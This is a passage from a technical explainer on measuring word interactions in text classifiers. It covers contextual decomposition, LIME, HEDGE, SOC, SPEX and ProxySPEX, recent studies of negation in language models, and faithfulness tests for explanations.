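If other words contribute as well, CD's subtraction gives half the difference between the interaction without those words and the interaction with them. Suppose the other words add an input of 1. The interaction of "waste" and "good" is then −0.32 without them and +0.72 with them, and CD's subtraction gives −0.52, which is outside the range between the two interactions.

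The gates are probably why the subtraction could separate positive from negative negations. In "waste of good", what "waste of" adds to the input gate is multiplied by the new content from "good". When CD scores "waste of" or "good" separately, it assigns this product to γ. When it scores the whole phrase, both factors belong to the phrase, so the product goes to β. The subtraction therefore recovers this product in full.

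An interaction score from CD probably mixes meaningful contributions from the gate products with contributions from tanh and σ that are hard to interpret. The negation experiment suggests that the gate products dominated in that LSTM, but nobody has shown that they do in other networks or for subtler combinations such as "waste" and "good".

The later version of CD by Singh and colleagues removes most of the problem by applying the function to the phrase part alone. The phrase then gets 0.76 in all three rows of the first table, and for the tanh with only "waste" and "good" the subtraction gives the correct −0.32. But their rule for biases still uses the context. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.6, the phrase's share of the bias would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 if the rest contributed −4 instead of −1. Jin and colleagues therefore object to this version too.

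### Is context dependence a fault?

One can reply that a local explanation should depend on context, because the user asked about this review, where "good" stands next to "waste of". Chen and colleagues deliberately include the effects of neighbouring spans in their own interaction measure, arguing that the interaction between two words depends closely on the words around them.

Jin and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a score that stays the same in every context describes the model's average behaviour, and that they are in effect treating the problem as global explanation. For instance, when they average the score of "very" in "The film is very interesting" over sampled neighbours, the average measures how much "very" tends to matter, which may differ from how much it mattered in that sentence.

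They think such averages can still explain a single prediction if arranged in a tree. A reader who sees "interesting" marked positive and "not interesting" marked negative can tell where the sentiment reversed. If the score of "interesting" had already taken "not" into account, it might be negative too, which would hide the reversal. Murdoch and colleagues had made almost the same criticism of the methods that preceded CD, whose word scores, they said, contained information about the whole document in unspecified ways.

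Specifying which words the score depends on resolves much of the disagreement. The four-term formula for an interaction keeps the remaining words the same in all four terms. Its result can therefore depend on "performance", as it should in a local explanation. But it measures the separate effects of "good" and "waste" in texts where the other word is absent.

CD's score for "good" fails that condition because it already includes some of the interaction between "waste" and "good". The objection is therefore a sound criticism of the subtraction, but a much weaker one of a phrase score that a user reads by itself, provided the user knows that the same phrase may get 0.60 in one review and 0.42 in another. Jin and colleagues also require a phrase to have the same score in every context, which is more than the subtraction needs. Each phrase's score only has to not depend on the other phrase in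 the pair.

### An exact sum with an uncertain division

The size of the resulting error is unknown. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, checked how closely CD's two parts add up to the true output of an LSTM language model and found an average discrepancy of less than one part in 100,000. They point out that this check does not detect errors in how CD divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words. They call these errors crucial for their purposes but did not measure them.

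It was crucial because they built a measure on CD's interactions. Decompositional interdependence (DI) compares the phrase part for two sets of words together with the phrase parts for each set:

DI(A, B) = ‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

Here h_A, h_B and h_AB are the phrase parts of the hidden state for A, for B and for both, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A DI of 0 means that the joint contribution equals the sum of the two separate ones. The sets do not have to be adjacent, so one could calculate DI for "waste" and "good" without including "of". With one-dimensional scores of 2.0, −1.5 and 2.3, as in the four-case model, DI would be 1.8/2.3, or about 0.78.

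The words in "piece of cake", in the sense of an easy task, should have a higher DI than those in "slice of cake", because the idiom's meaning does not come from its words. Saphra and Lopez calculated DI for pairs of words in English sentences, rather than for idioms, and compared it with the distance between the words in the grammatical structure. Words that were close in the structure generally had a higher DI, even among pairs with the same number of words between them. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "trick" is directly attached to "questions" but is four steps from "the".

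They also trained LSTMs on artificial text with a known rule. A closing symbol always came a fixed number of symbols after an opening one, much as readers expect "or" after "either". In one version, the sequences between the two symbols also appeared frequently elsewhere, so the network could memorise them. Networks trained on that version predicted the closing symbol well after familiar sequences but failed after new ones, as if they had never learned the rule.

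When Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, however, they found that these networks had learned its link to the closing symbol, and sooner than networks trained on the other version. DI between the opening symbol and the sequence after it was also much higher, so the prediction had come to depend on their combination. Although CD's division of credit is uncertain, its interactions can evidently reveal something about a network that the network's predictions do not.

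DI is less useful for explaining a sentiment label. It measures the size of an interaction but not its sign, so a high value for "waste" and "good" would not show whether "good" made the review more or less negative. DI also uses the same subtraction as the negation experiment, so it is affected by the same cancellation inside tanh and σ.

### Negation inside the language models of 2026

The LSTM in the negation experiment dates from 2018 and had a hidden state of 168 numbers. Researchers who studied negation in 2026 used transformers with billions of parameters, tasks other than sentiment, and methods other than CD, but they also found that negation is more than a sum of word effects.

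In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They argue that a model cannot get the answer by adding what "not" suggests to what "amphibian" suggests, because "not" can go with any concept and suggests nothing in particular. The models preferred the right answer to a wrong one in only 45% to 58% of negated sentences, compared with 92% to 97% of sentences without negation.

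Adding the negation still shifted the models' outputs in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but attention in the later layers pushed the ordinary answer back up. When Zhou and colleagues blocked that attention in Mistral-7B, its accuracy on negated sentences rose from 45% to 66%. They also found that the mechanism that handles negation correctly in Mistral and Llama 3.1 builds a representation of the whole negated phrase in the middle layers, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". It also suppresses the negated concept itself, but more weakly.

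Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the question correctly without the negation, it repeated that answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

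Their account of the mechanism differs somewhat. Inside Gemma 3, the negation weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", keeps the information that the answer should be a city, and promotes a default alternative such as "Paris". This default hardly changes with the answer the model has to exclude, whereas the representation Zhou and colleagues describe is specific to the negated phrase. The two teams used different models and prompts, which may explain the difference.

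The most direct evidence of an interaction comes from Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and asked whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. The claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, but "John visited PlaceB" should be undetermined with or without the negation, because the assumption is about another event. They write the rule as a product, m × p × q, where m is 1 if the two events match and 0 otherwise, and p and q are each +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. The result is 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for undetermined.

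To test whether models work this way, Doan and colleagues located the parts of the internal state that encode whether the events match and whether p and q agree. They started from prompts where the events did not match and replaced one or both parts with values from other prompts. In Qwen3-8B, replacing a single part produced the predicted true or false answer in at most 3% of cases. Replacing both produced it in 92% of cases where the prediction was "false" and 98% where it was "true". In Phi-4 Mini, replacing both parts produced the predicted answer in 63% and 92% of these cases, respectively, and replacing a single part did so in at most 12.5%. They conclude that the two parts interact, but not that the models literally multiply them.

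## Measuring interactions directly

Four runs of the classifier are enough to measure a suspected interaction between "waste" and "good". The inputs are "a waste of good performance", "a waste of performance", "a of good performance" and "a of performance". The interaction is the first output minus the second and third, plus the fourth, as in the four-case example. This works for any classifier, and the result is specific to this review because the other three words stay in place.

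For a short text, one can check every pair this way. The pairs share the runs on the full text and on the texts with one word removed, so the 190 pairs in a 20-word review take 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 runs, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. A 160-word Yelp review takes about 12,900. But checking pairs misses interactions among three words, and it measures each pair in only one context. If the review also contains "dreadful", the probability of NEGATIVE may stay near 1 whether or not "waste" or "good" is removed. The methods below test larger groups or vary the surrounding words. A 20-word review has more than a million groups of words, so these methods have to search among them rather than test them all.

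### Adding interactions to LIME's surrogate

The smallest change to LIME is to add a product term to its linear model:

g = b₀ + b₁ · waste + b₂ · good + b₁₂ · waste · good

The last term contributes only when both words are present. On the four-case model the fit is now exact, with coefficients of 0, 2.0, −1.5 and 1.8. The word scores no longer include part of the interaction, so they stay the same at any bandwidth. With all 190 pairs of a 20-word review, the surrogate has 211 coefficients, which 5,000 samples are enough to estimate. For a 160-word review it would have more coefficients than samples, so the method would need a way to select which pairs to include.

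Mahé, the method that *Can I trust you more?* introduced in 2018, selects groups of interacting words with a small neural network and uses product terms only as a baseline. The network learns to predict the classifier's outputs from the word-presence vectors of 5,000 perturbed texts. If several words have large weights into the same unit of its first hidden layer, the network is probably combining them, so Mahé treats them as a candidate group. Training this one network is enough to find groups of any size. Mahé then leaves LIME's linear fit unchanged and trains another small network for each group on the remaining errors.

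One of its examples is an SST review, "the film is really not so much bad as bland". With word scores alone, the surrogate of an LSTM has an R² of 0.62. Adding a term for "not" and "bad" raises it to 0.75, and adding another for "not", "bad" and "bland" raises it to 0.92. Including "film" in the group raises it only to 0.93. The words in a group do not have to be adjacent.

Mahé freezes the word scores, so they keep their share of the interaction. If we fit the four-case model with equal weights, "waste" and "good" stay at 2.9 and −0.6, and the pair's score in the full review is the leftover error of 0.45, not 1.8. In the narrower neighbourhood with e = 0.2, it would be only 0.05. A small interaction score from Mahé therefore doesn't mean the interaction is weak. In the "bland" review, the largest interaction score is 0.119 and the largest word score is 0.744, although the interactions raise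 R² by 0.3. To recover the 1.8, we can run the pair's small network on all four combinations of the two words and apply the four-term formula.

Mahé also shows how consistently an LSTM combines particular words. The interaction between "not" and "good" was negative in 97% of the 213 sentences where Mahé detected it, and the interaction between "not" and "miss" was positive in 98% of 133. "Bad" and "worst" had a positive interaction in 96% of 44 sentences, presumably because "worst" adds less when the review already contains "bad". Two words can therefore interact because they express the same sentiment, without either changing the other's meaning.

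To test whether this consistency was a coincidence, Mahé's developers retrained the LSTM on perturbed copies of one sentence, with the sign of one interaction reversed. The sign then reversed in nearly all the other sentences too, while accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average. This is good evidence that the LSTM handled the pair in much the same way across sentences.

Mahé found at least one interaction in more than 95% of SST sentences, which is evidence against the idea that an LSTM mostly adds up words. But some of these interactions may be as uninteresting as the one between "bad" and "worst", and the network isn't guaranteed to find the right groups. The developers also recommend fewer than 100 words per text, to keep training under about 40 seconds.

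### HEDGE: cutting where the interaction is lowest

Chen and colleagues proposed HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation) as an answer to their question about "good". It starts with the whole review as one span. At each step, it calculates the interaction between the two parts that each possible cut would create, and cuts where the result is lowest. Words that interact strongly should therefore stay together longest. A review of n words is split into single words after n − 1 cuts, and the sequence of cuts forms a tree.

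Chen and colleagues measure interactions in probabilities. On the four-case model, the options for the first cut are:

| Left half | Right half | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | "waste of good performance" | 0 |
| "a waste" | "of good performance" | 0.35 |
| "a waste of" | "good performance" | 0.35 |
| "a waste of good" | "performance" | 0 |

HEDGE therefore first cuts off "a" and "performance", in either order, leaving the span "waste of good". It then separates "waste" from "good".

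After the first cut there are other spans around the two halves, and the interaction may depend on them. HEDGE averages over their presence and absence with the Shapley interaction index, which extends the idea of the Shapley value to pairs. For two halves j₁ and j₂ the index is

φ(j₁, j₂) = sum over S of w(S) · [f(S, j₁, j₂) − f(S, j₁) − f(S, j₂) + f(S)]

where S runs through all sets of other spans, including the empty set. In each f, the classifier sees only the listed spans, with a padding token in place of every other word. The number of sets doubles with each additional span, so HEDGE considers only a few neighbouring spans, two in the experiments. The weights are

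w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!

where |S| is the number of spans in S, and M counts the two halves and their neighbours. With two neighbours, the context without either gets a weight of 1/3, the context with both gets 1/3, and the two contexts with one neighbour get 1/6 each.

To calculate the interaction between "waste" and "of good", HEDGE applies the four-term formula four times, to them alone, with "a", with "performance" and with both, which takes 16 runs of the classifier. Over the whole procedure, HEDGE considers 190 possible cuts in a 20-word review, counting a cut again each time it is reconsidered. The total is at most 3,040 runs, and fewer if the software stores earlier outputs.

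HEDGE also gives each span in the tree a score:

ψ(span) = f(predicted class) − highest f of any other class

Here the classifier receives only the span. If there are two classes and the predicted one has probability p, the score is 2p − 1, which is zero when the classifier is undecided. In the four-case model, "waste" scores 0.76, "of good" scores −0.64 and "waste of good" scores 0.82.

The tree Chen and colleagues print for the real classifier has the same pattern. "Waste of good" has the highest score of any span in the tree. In their appendix, which explains an LSTM, "of good" is positive by itself, and adding "waste" turns it negative. They conclude that the other words dominate "good".

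Every tree ends in single words, so "waste" has a score too, and "waste of good" scores higher. Adding "of good" to "waste" must have made the classifier more confident of NEGATIVE, as in the four-case model. The increase could still come from "of" rather than "good". Someone would have to run the classifier on "waste of" separately, because that span overlaps "of good" and the same tree cannot contain both.

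### When the lowest interaction is not the weakest

HEDGE is supposed to cut at the weakest interaction, but the published formula picks the lowest value, which can be a strong negative interaction. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, object that this ignores words that reduce each other's effects. If "dull" and "boring" each raise the probability of NEGATIVE from 0.50 to 0.88, and together raise it to 0.92, their interaction is 0.92 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.34. HEDGE would separate them before cutting off a word that interacts with no others.

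The sign of the interaction also depends on the predicted label. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a positive review contains the phrase "not a bad". BERT predicted POSITIVE, and its tree kept the phrase together. An LSTM predicted NEGATIVE, and Chen and colleagues conclude from its tree that it missed the interaction between "not" and "bad". They may be right, but the LSTM may also have combined the words in favour of POSITIVE, only too weakly to change the label. The interaction would then be negative for the label NEGATIVE, and HEDGE would tend to separate the words early in that case too. Taking the absolute value would remove the ambiguity, and users of the released code, UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, would need to check whether it does so.

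Each span score is computed with the rest of the review replaced by padding. This keeps the interaction with "waste" out of the score of "good", which is necessary when subtracting word scores from phrase scores. But the score of "waste of good" shows how the classifier treats the phrase by itself, which may differ from what the phrase contributed to this review. The formula also doesn't subtract the output for a text made only of padding. If a classifier gives that text a 0.6 probability of NEGATIVE, every neutral word in a negative review gets a score of 0.2.

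### Building phrases upwards

Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure, which starts from single words and repeatedly merges the neighbouring spans with the strongest interaction. For "a waste of good performance", it joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, so the tree never contained "waste of good". They say this happens because interaction scores have larger errors at levels with many small spans, and a wrong merge at the bottom affects everything above it.

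In the four-case model, the reason may be simpler. "Waste" interacts with "good", but "of" stands between them. None of the four pairs of neighbouring words interacts, so the first merge is arbitrary. If it joins "good" to "performance", the span "waste of good" can no longer appear. Splitting the text from the top down avoids this because it compares long stretches of text first, and any cut between "waste" and "good" shows the interaction.

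ACD, the clustering method of Singh and colleagues, also builds its tree from the bottom up. It extends phrases by a neighbouring word and ranks the results by how much the CD score rises. Singh and colleagues call this rise an interaction, but they do not subtract the new word's own score. With the scores of the four-case model, extending "waste of" by "good" raises the score by only 0.3, although the interaction is 1.8. A neighbouring word with a high score of its own causes a large rise even if the classifier merely adds its effect. ACD's choice of what to join therefore depends more on high scores than on interactions. The reader can still look for interactions in the finished tree by comparing the score of a phrase with the scores of its parts.

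An ACD tree can show a developer where a prediction went wrong. In one example, an LSTM labelled a negative SST review as positive. The tree showed that the LSTM had correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, and that the score became wrong only where the two phrases joined. A list of word scores would not have shown that the error came from combining the phrases.

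ACD's clustering works with any method that can score a phrase. Jin and colleagues used it with their own scores on a network that identifies relations between people. The clustering picked out "a sister" followed by a person's name as the pattern behind the label "siblings".

### Averaging over sampled contexts

Jin and colleagues' scores address the problem that a phrase's CD score depends on the words around it. They define the importance of a phrase as the change in the output when one masks it, averaged over many possible surroundings. Their simpler method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), calculates this directly, without access to the network's internals. To score "waste of", it would proceed as follows:

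1. A language model trained on reviews replaces the ten words nearest to the phrase. In a five-word review, that means all the other words.
2. SOC runs the classifier on the new text, and again with padding in place of "waste of".
3. It records the difference, repeats the procedure for 20 sampled contexts and averages the results.

This takes 40 runs per phrase. A binary tree over a 20-word review has 39 nodes, so scoring all of them takes 1,560 runs. SOC scores only the phrases it is given. For SST, Jin and colleagues scored the phrases in the treebank's grammatical trees. In one negative review, SOC identified "a breath of fresh air" as a positive segment.

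The sampling makes the subtraction from the previous section more reliable. If the sampled contexts for "good" never contain "waste", and vice versa, SOC gives the two words 2.0 and −1.5 in the four-case model and the phrase with both words 2.3, so the interaction is correctly 1.8. But the language model may occasionally put the other word back in. If it does so in a tenth of the samples for each word, the scores become 2.18 and −1.32, and the interaction falls to 1.44. This is still much closer to 1.8 than the zero that results from averaging equally over contexts with and without the other word.

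SCD, their variant of CD, applies the same idea inside the network. At each tanh or σ, the phrase part becomes

β′ = average over sampled h of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)]

where h is the total input in a sampled context. Take the earlier tanh example, in which the phrase contributes 1, and suppose that the sampled contexts contribute −1.5, 0 and +1.5 equally often. The phrase then gets (0.44 + 0.76 + 0.08)/3 = 0.43, whichever of the three the real review contains. CD would give it between 0.42 and 0.76, depending on the review.

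SCD treats the products in an LSTM's gates in the same way, as the average difference the phrase makes. It therefore includes products of the phrase and its context in the phrase part, whereas CD assigns them to the rest. SCD includes them only as averages over sampled contexts, so the score of "waste of" would reflect how the LSTM usually combines the phrase with other words, not how it combined the phrase with "good" in this review.

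Both methods need a language model that produces realistic neighbouring words. Padding the context would be easier, but Jin and colleagues found that it worked much worse on BERT. HEDGE always uses padding, which is a reason to treat its scores for transformers with some caution.

### Words that are far apart

HEDGE and ACD join only neighbouring words, so every group they show is an unbroken span. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this can hide important combinations. One of their examples is "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring". "Courage" and "is inspiring" belong together, but a tree of spans cannot join them without the six words in between. They add that the restriction does not match how a transformer works, because self-attention compares all positions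 of a text at once.

How much this matters for sentiment is unclear. Jin and colleagues found that sampling a wider context improved their scores only up to a point, which fits their assumption that words seldom interact with distant ones. In Mahé's experiment with an LSTM, interacting words had an average of 1.3 other words between them, though the average for "bad" and "worst" was 5.5. Most interactions in a film review are probably between nearby words, but the upward version of HEDGE still made an error because "waste" and "good" were not adjacent.

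The alternative that Ju and colleagues propose also merges upwards, but it can merge any two groups, wherever they are. It starts from an ordinary attribution method A and measures how much the presence of one group changes the score of the other:

interaction = |A(g₁) − A(g₁ without g₂)| + |A(g₂) − A(g₂ without g₁)|

With leave-one-out scores, both differences are 1.8 in the four-case model, so the total of 3.6 is twice the interaction. The formula takes absolute values, so it also joins words that weaken each other, such as "dull" and "boring".

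The method also works with LIME. To get the score of "good" without "waste", it refits the linear model using only the perturbed texts that lack "waste". On the four-case model with equal weights, this changes the score of "good" from −0.6 to −1.5. Doing the same for "waste" without "good" changes its score from 2.9 to 2.0, for a total change of 1.8. The extra fits need no new runs of the classifier. The word "of" would not be a problem in either version, because both would merge "waste" and "good" in the first step.

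A 20-word review requires 361 interaction scores. Leave-one-out takes about three model runs per score, or about 1,100 in total, though reusing outputs cuts that roughly in half. The resulting hierarchy is harder to read than a tree of spans because the words in a group may be scattered across the sentence, so Ju and colleagues display only the newly merged group at each level. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, have since proposed a faster method for building hierarchies that can also group words that are not adjacent.

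### SPEX: finding a few interactions among millions

Merging pairs step by step can still miss a group of words whose effect appears only when all of them are present. Earlier interaction indices, such as Faith-Shap, avoid this by giving a score to every group up to a chosen size. A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and in practice these indices are limited to texts of about 20 words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for texts of up to about 1,000 words that assumes only a few groups matter.

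SPEX (Spectral Explainer) replaces words with a mask token and fits a surrogate based on the Fourier transform. This version of the transform writes the classifier's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of words. A term counts with a minus sign if an odd number of its words are present, and with a plus sign otherwise. For the four-case model, the coefficients are:

| Group | Coefficient |
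|---|---|
| no words | 0.70 |
| "waste" | −1.45 |
| "good" | 0.30 |
| "waste" and "good" | 0.45 |

With both words present, the Fourier surrogate's output is 0.70 + 1.45 − 0.30 + 0.45 = 2.3, the correct value. Multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives 2.9 and −0.6, the same scores as the additive fit with equal weights. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of 1.8, which the additive scores leave out. In a longer text, four times a pair's coefficient is the pair's interaction averaged over all ways of masking the other words.

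For a review with a dozen different words, one can run all 4,096 masked versions and calculate every coefficient exactly. Longer texts have too many versions, so SPEX chooses the masks in a way that lets it find the large coefficients without checking every group:

1. It runs the classifier on a batch of 256 masked texts. A small Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 totals, each of which adds up many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one of them.
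2. It repeats the batch with a certain set of words switched, masking those that were present and restoring those that were masked. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words.
3. After several such repetitions, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group. Switching "never" alone, for instance, reverses the sign for the group "never" and "fails", but switching both words does not.
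4. It subtracts the coefficients it has identified from the totals, which can make further ones identifiable, and continues until it finds nothing new.

The sets of switched words come from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message even when some of its bits arrive wrong. Small contributions from other groups can distort some of the signs, but with the code SPEX can still identify the right group. With the settings used in the experiments, SPEX handles groups of up to about five words.

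Kang and colleagues' main example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". These scores are understandable because masking "never" leaves "Her acting … fails to impress", which the classifier labels negative. But a reader could conclude from them that the classifier treats "fails" as praise. SPEX instead identifies "never" and "fails" as a pair with a positive interaction.

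SPEX only needs a model's outputs, so it can also explain language models that users access through a web service. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The correct answer was not to pull the lever, but the model got it wrong 92% of the time. SHAP identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.

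SPEX can fail if many small interactions determine the output instead of a few large ones. It also takes a lot of compute, since a text of 100 words requires about 20,000 runs of the model.

### ProxySPEX: trees in place of designed masks

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. For a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one word or image patch from a group. More than 80% of the time, the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. A search can therefore start with single words and build on those that matter.

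ProxySPEX does this search with gradient boosted trees, a standard machine learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. It masks words at random, runs the classifier and trains the trees to predict the outputs. A tree that splits first on whether "waste" is present, and then on "good" in each branch, can represent all four cases of the example. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set in two of the tasks.

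Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) masked texts for an input of n words. For 100 words, that is about 1,300 to 5,300, so the largest setting takes about as many runs as LIME's default. The data also have the same form as LIME's, so the main change for a LIME user is replacing the linear model with trees. This makes ProxySPEX the most practical of these methods for long reviews.

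The trees are built one question at a time, so they easily find an interaction if at least one of its words also has an effect by itself, as "waste" does in the four-case model. But if two words matter only in combination and their separate effects average out to zero, no first question looks useful and the trees may miss the pair. SPEX does not have this problem, because it identifies each group directly.

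SPEX and ProxySPEX are also less local than LIME. They mask each word about half the time and give all masked texts equal weight. For a 200-word review, nearly every masked text is missing between 80 and 120 words, so the interactions they measure are averages over texts with large gaps. The interaction between "waste" and "good" may be stronger or weaker in these texts than in the full review. But once ProxySPEX has found a promising pair, the user can measure that pair's interaction in the full review with the four runs described at the start of this section.

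## Testing an explanation against the model

For the same prediction, "good" can get a negative score from one method, a positive score from another and zero from a third. There is no list of correct scores for a trained network, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Some tests compare an explanation with what the model computes (faithfulness), some with what people expect (plausibility), and several mix the two. Many of these tests would give the same result whether or not an explanation captures the interaction between "waste" and "good".

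### Classifiers that use only a few known words

Researchers can get around the missing answers by building a classifier simple enough to read. In the 2016 test mentioned earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues did this with logistic regressions and decision trees for book and DVD reviews. Each prediction depended on at most ten words, and LIME found over 90% of them on average. Ten words picked at random from a review with 100 different words would include about 10% of the words that the prediction depended on.

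LIME had favourable conditions, with 15,000 perturbed texts per review, three times the software's default, and settings that Ribeiro and colleagues tuned by cross-validation. A simpler method, which removed the most influential words one at a time until the label changed, did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

The correct answer is known here, but it only lists the words the classifier uses. If a rule requires both "not" and "bad", LIME gets perfect recall by listing both words, just as it would for a classifier that adds a score for each word. Recall also ignores the signs of LIME's scores and any irrelevant words in its list. Success on a decision tree that uses ten words is only weak evidence that LIME can explain BERT.

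In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the scores by declaring a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and checking whether removing them changed the classifier's label. A simulated user predicted the result from the explanation alone, by removing the same words from LIME's linear model. Predictions made with LIME were more accurate than those made with three other methods, for four kinds of classifier and on both sets of reviews. The additive scores were therefore good enough to predict many changes of label, but a word's effect can reverse without changing the label, as happens with "good" in the four-case model.

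### Agreement with a linear model and with human raters

An LSTM has no such list of words. In 2018, Murdoch and colleagues compared each word's score with its coefficient in a separate bag-of-words model trained on the same reviews. They argued that the coefficients of an accurate linear model rank words sensibly, so good scores for an LSTM should be related to them. On SST, CD had the highest correlation of the five methods, 0.758, followed by Integrated Gradients with 0.724 and leave-one-out with 0.510. On Yelp, cell decomposition had the highest, 0.560, and CD was second with 0.520.

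CD also came first in their separation test on longer phrases, with 0.74, but the other methods ranked in a different order, so the two tests evidently measure different things. The gradient had the lowest correlation on SST but the second-best separation. Integrated Gradients fell from second to fourth and gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

Jin and colleagues repeated the word test in 2019 and added one for phrases, correlating the phrases' scores with their human sentiment ratings in SST. They did not train their classifiers on the phrase ratings.

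| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CD with the later rules (ACD) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Masking the word or phrase | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Average over the training texts | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On the LSTM, CD now ranks slightly below masking, which for single words is leave-one-out, whereas Murdoch and colleagues found CD far ahead. Both teams tested an LSTM on SST, so the ranking must depend on details such as how they trained the network and what they replaced removed words with. CD does poorly on BERT, with a word correlation of 0.005 on a task about relations between people and organisations.

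The row for the later rules fits the theory poorly. These rules apply tanh to the phrase part alone, which makes subtracting phrase scores more accurate in the small examples given earlier, but they have by far the lowest correlations on a real LSTM. Either they lose something important in the gates, or the correlations do not measure what makes the subtraction accurate.

There is a good case for the second possibility, because a bag-of-words model gives "good" the same coefficient in every review, so the scores that match it best will be those that depend least on the review. The best result for words on the LSTM comes from averaging a word's effect over the training texts, which reached 0.91 on Yelp. That average may be an excellent summary of how the LSTM usually treats "good", but it doesn't show what "good" did in "a waste of good performance".

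The phrase ratings are more useful because they cover combinations. A method that adds up the scores of "not" and "interesting" will tend to give "not interesting" the wrong score. However, raters judged the phrases without seeing the rest of the sentence, so this test also favours scores that leave out context. It too measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Where BERT gets a phrase wrong, a faithful score differs from the raters' score and lowers the correlation.

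### Deleting the top-scored words

A more direct test is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see how far the classifier's confidence falls. Chen and colleagues did this in 2020 with the top 20% of words. Their measure is the AOPC:

AOPC = average over all reviews of [p(predicted class | review) − p(predicted class | review without its top words)]

A higher AOPC means the deleted words mattered more. The scores used for HEDGE were those of the single words at the bottom of the tree. SampleShapley estimates Shapley values from random samples, and KernelSHAP estimates them with a weighted linear fit to masked texts.

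| Method | LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.335 |
| CD | 0.384 | not tested | 0.495 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.223 |

For the LSTM on SST, the top four methods are within 0.02 of one another, and it is hard to conclude much from their order without margins of error. CD is clearly lower. It ranks last on IMDB and second to last on SST.

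The most striking result is LIME's sharp drop on BERT, to 0.134. A row for randomly chosen words would have shown whether that score is better than chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that LIME is not fully capable of interpreting such a deep network. But the way LIME was set up for BERT, such as its settings or the class it explained, seems at least as likely a cause as its additive surrogate, because KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to texts with missing words and scored 0.411 on the same network. LIME also performed at chance on BERT in Mihaila and colleagues' comparison, where there were similar reasons to suspect the setup.

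The ranking also depends on the scale. Chen and colleagues also report a score they call "log-odds", which is the average change in the logarithm of the probability when padding replaces the top words. On BERT and SST, leave-one-out is second of seven methods by AOPC but sixth by this score. On a log scale, a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 is as large as one from 1.0 to 0.1, so a few reviews where the probability falls close to zero can determine the ranking.

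Deleting the top-ranked words shows almost nothing about how words interact. In the four-case model, deleting "waste" lowers the probability of NEGATIVE by 0.73, from 0.91 to 0.18. Every method that ranks "waste" first therefore gets the same result when the test deletes one word, regardless of how it scores "good".

If the test deletes two words, it can penalise a correct explanation. Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of +0.3, which is accurate for this review, so the test deletes "good" along with "waste". The probability then falls by only 0.41, to 0.50. If a method scores "good" at −0.6, the test instead deletes "waste" and a word that has no effect, and the probability still falls by 0.73.

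Leave-one-out has an advantage when the test deletes very few words. If the test deletes only one, leave-one-out always picks the best word, because it has already tried deleting each one. Chen and colleagues found that it beat HEDGE when the test deleted a small percentage of words, and they suspected this was the reason.

### Why CD comes first in one study and last in another

Murdoch and colleagues did not test LIME or any Shapley method, and Chen and colleagues did not test gradients. Only leave-one-out and CD were tested in both studies. CD outperformed leave-one-out in Murdoch and colleagues' study, 0.758 to 0.510, but did worse in Chen and colleagues' study, 0.384 to 0.441.

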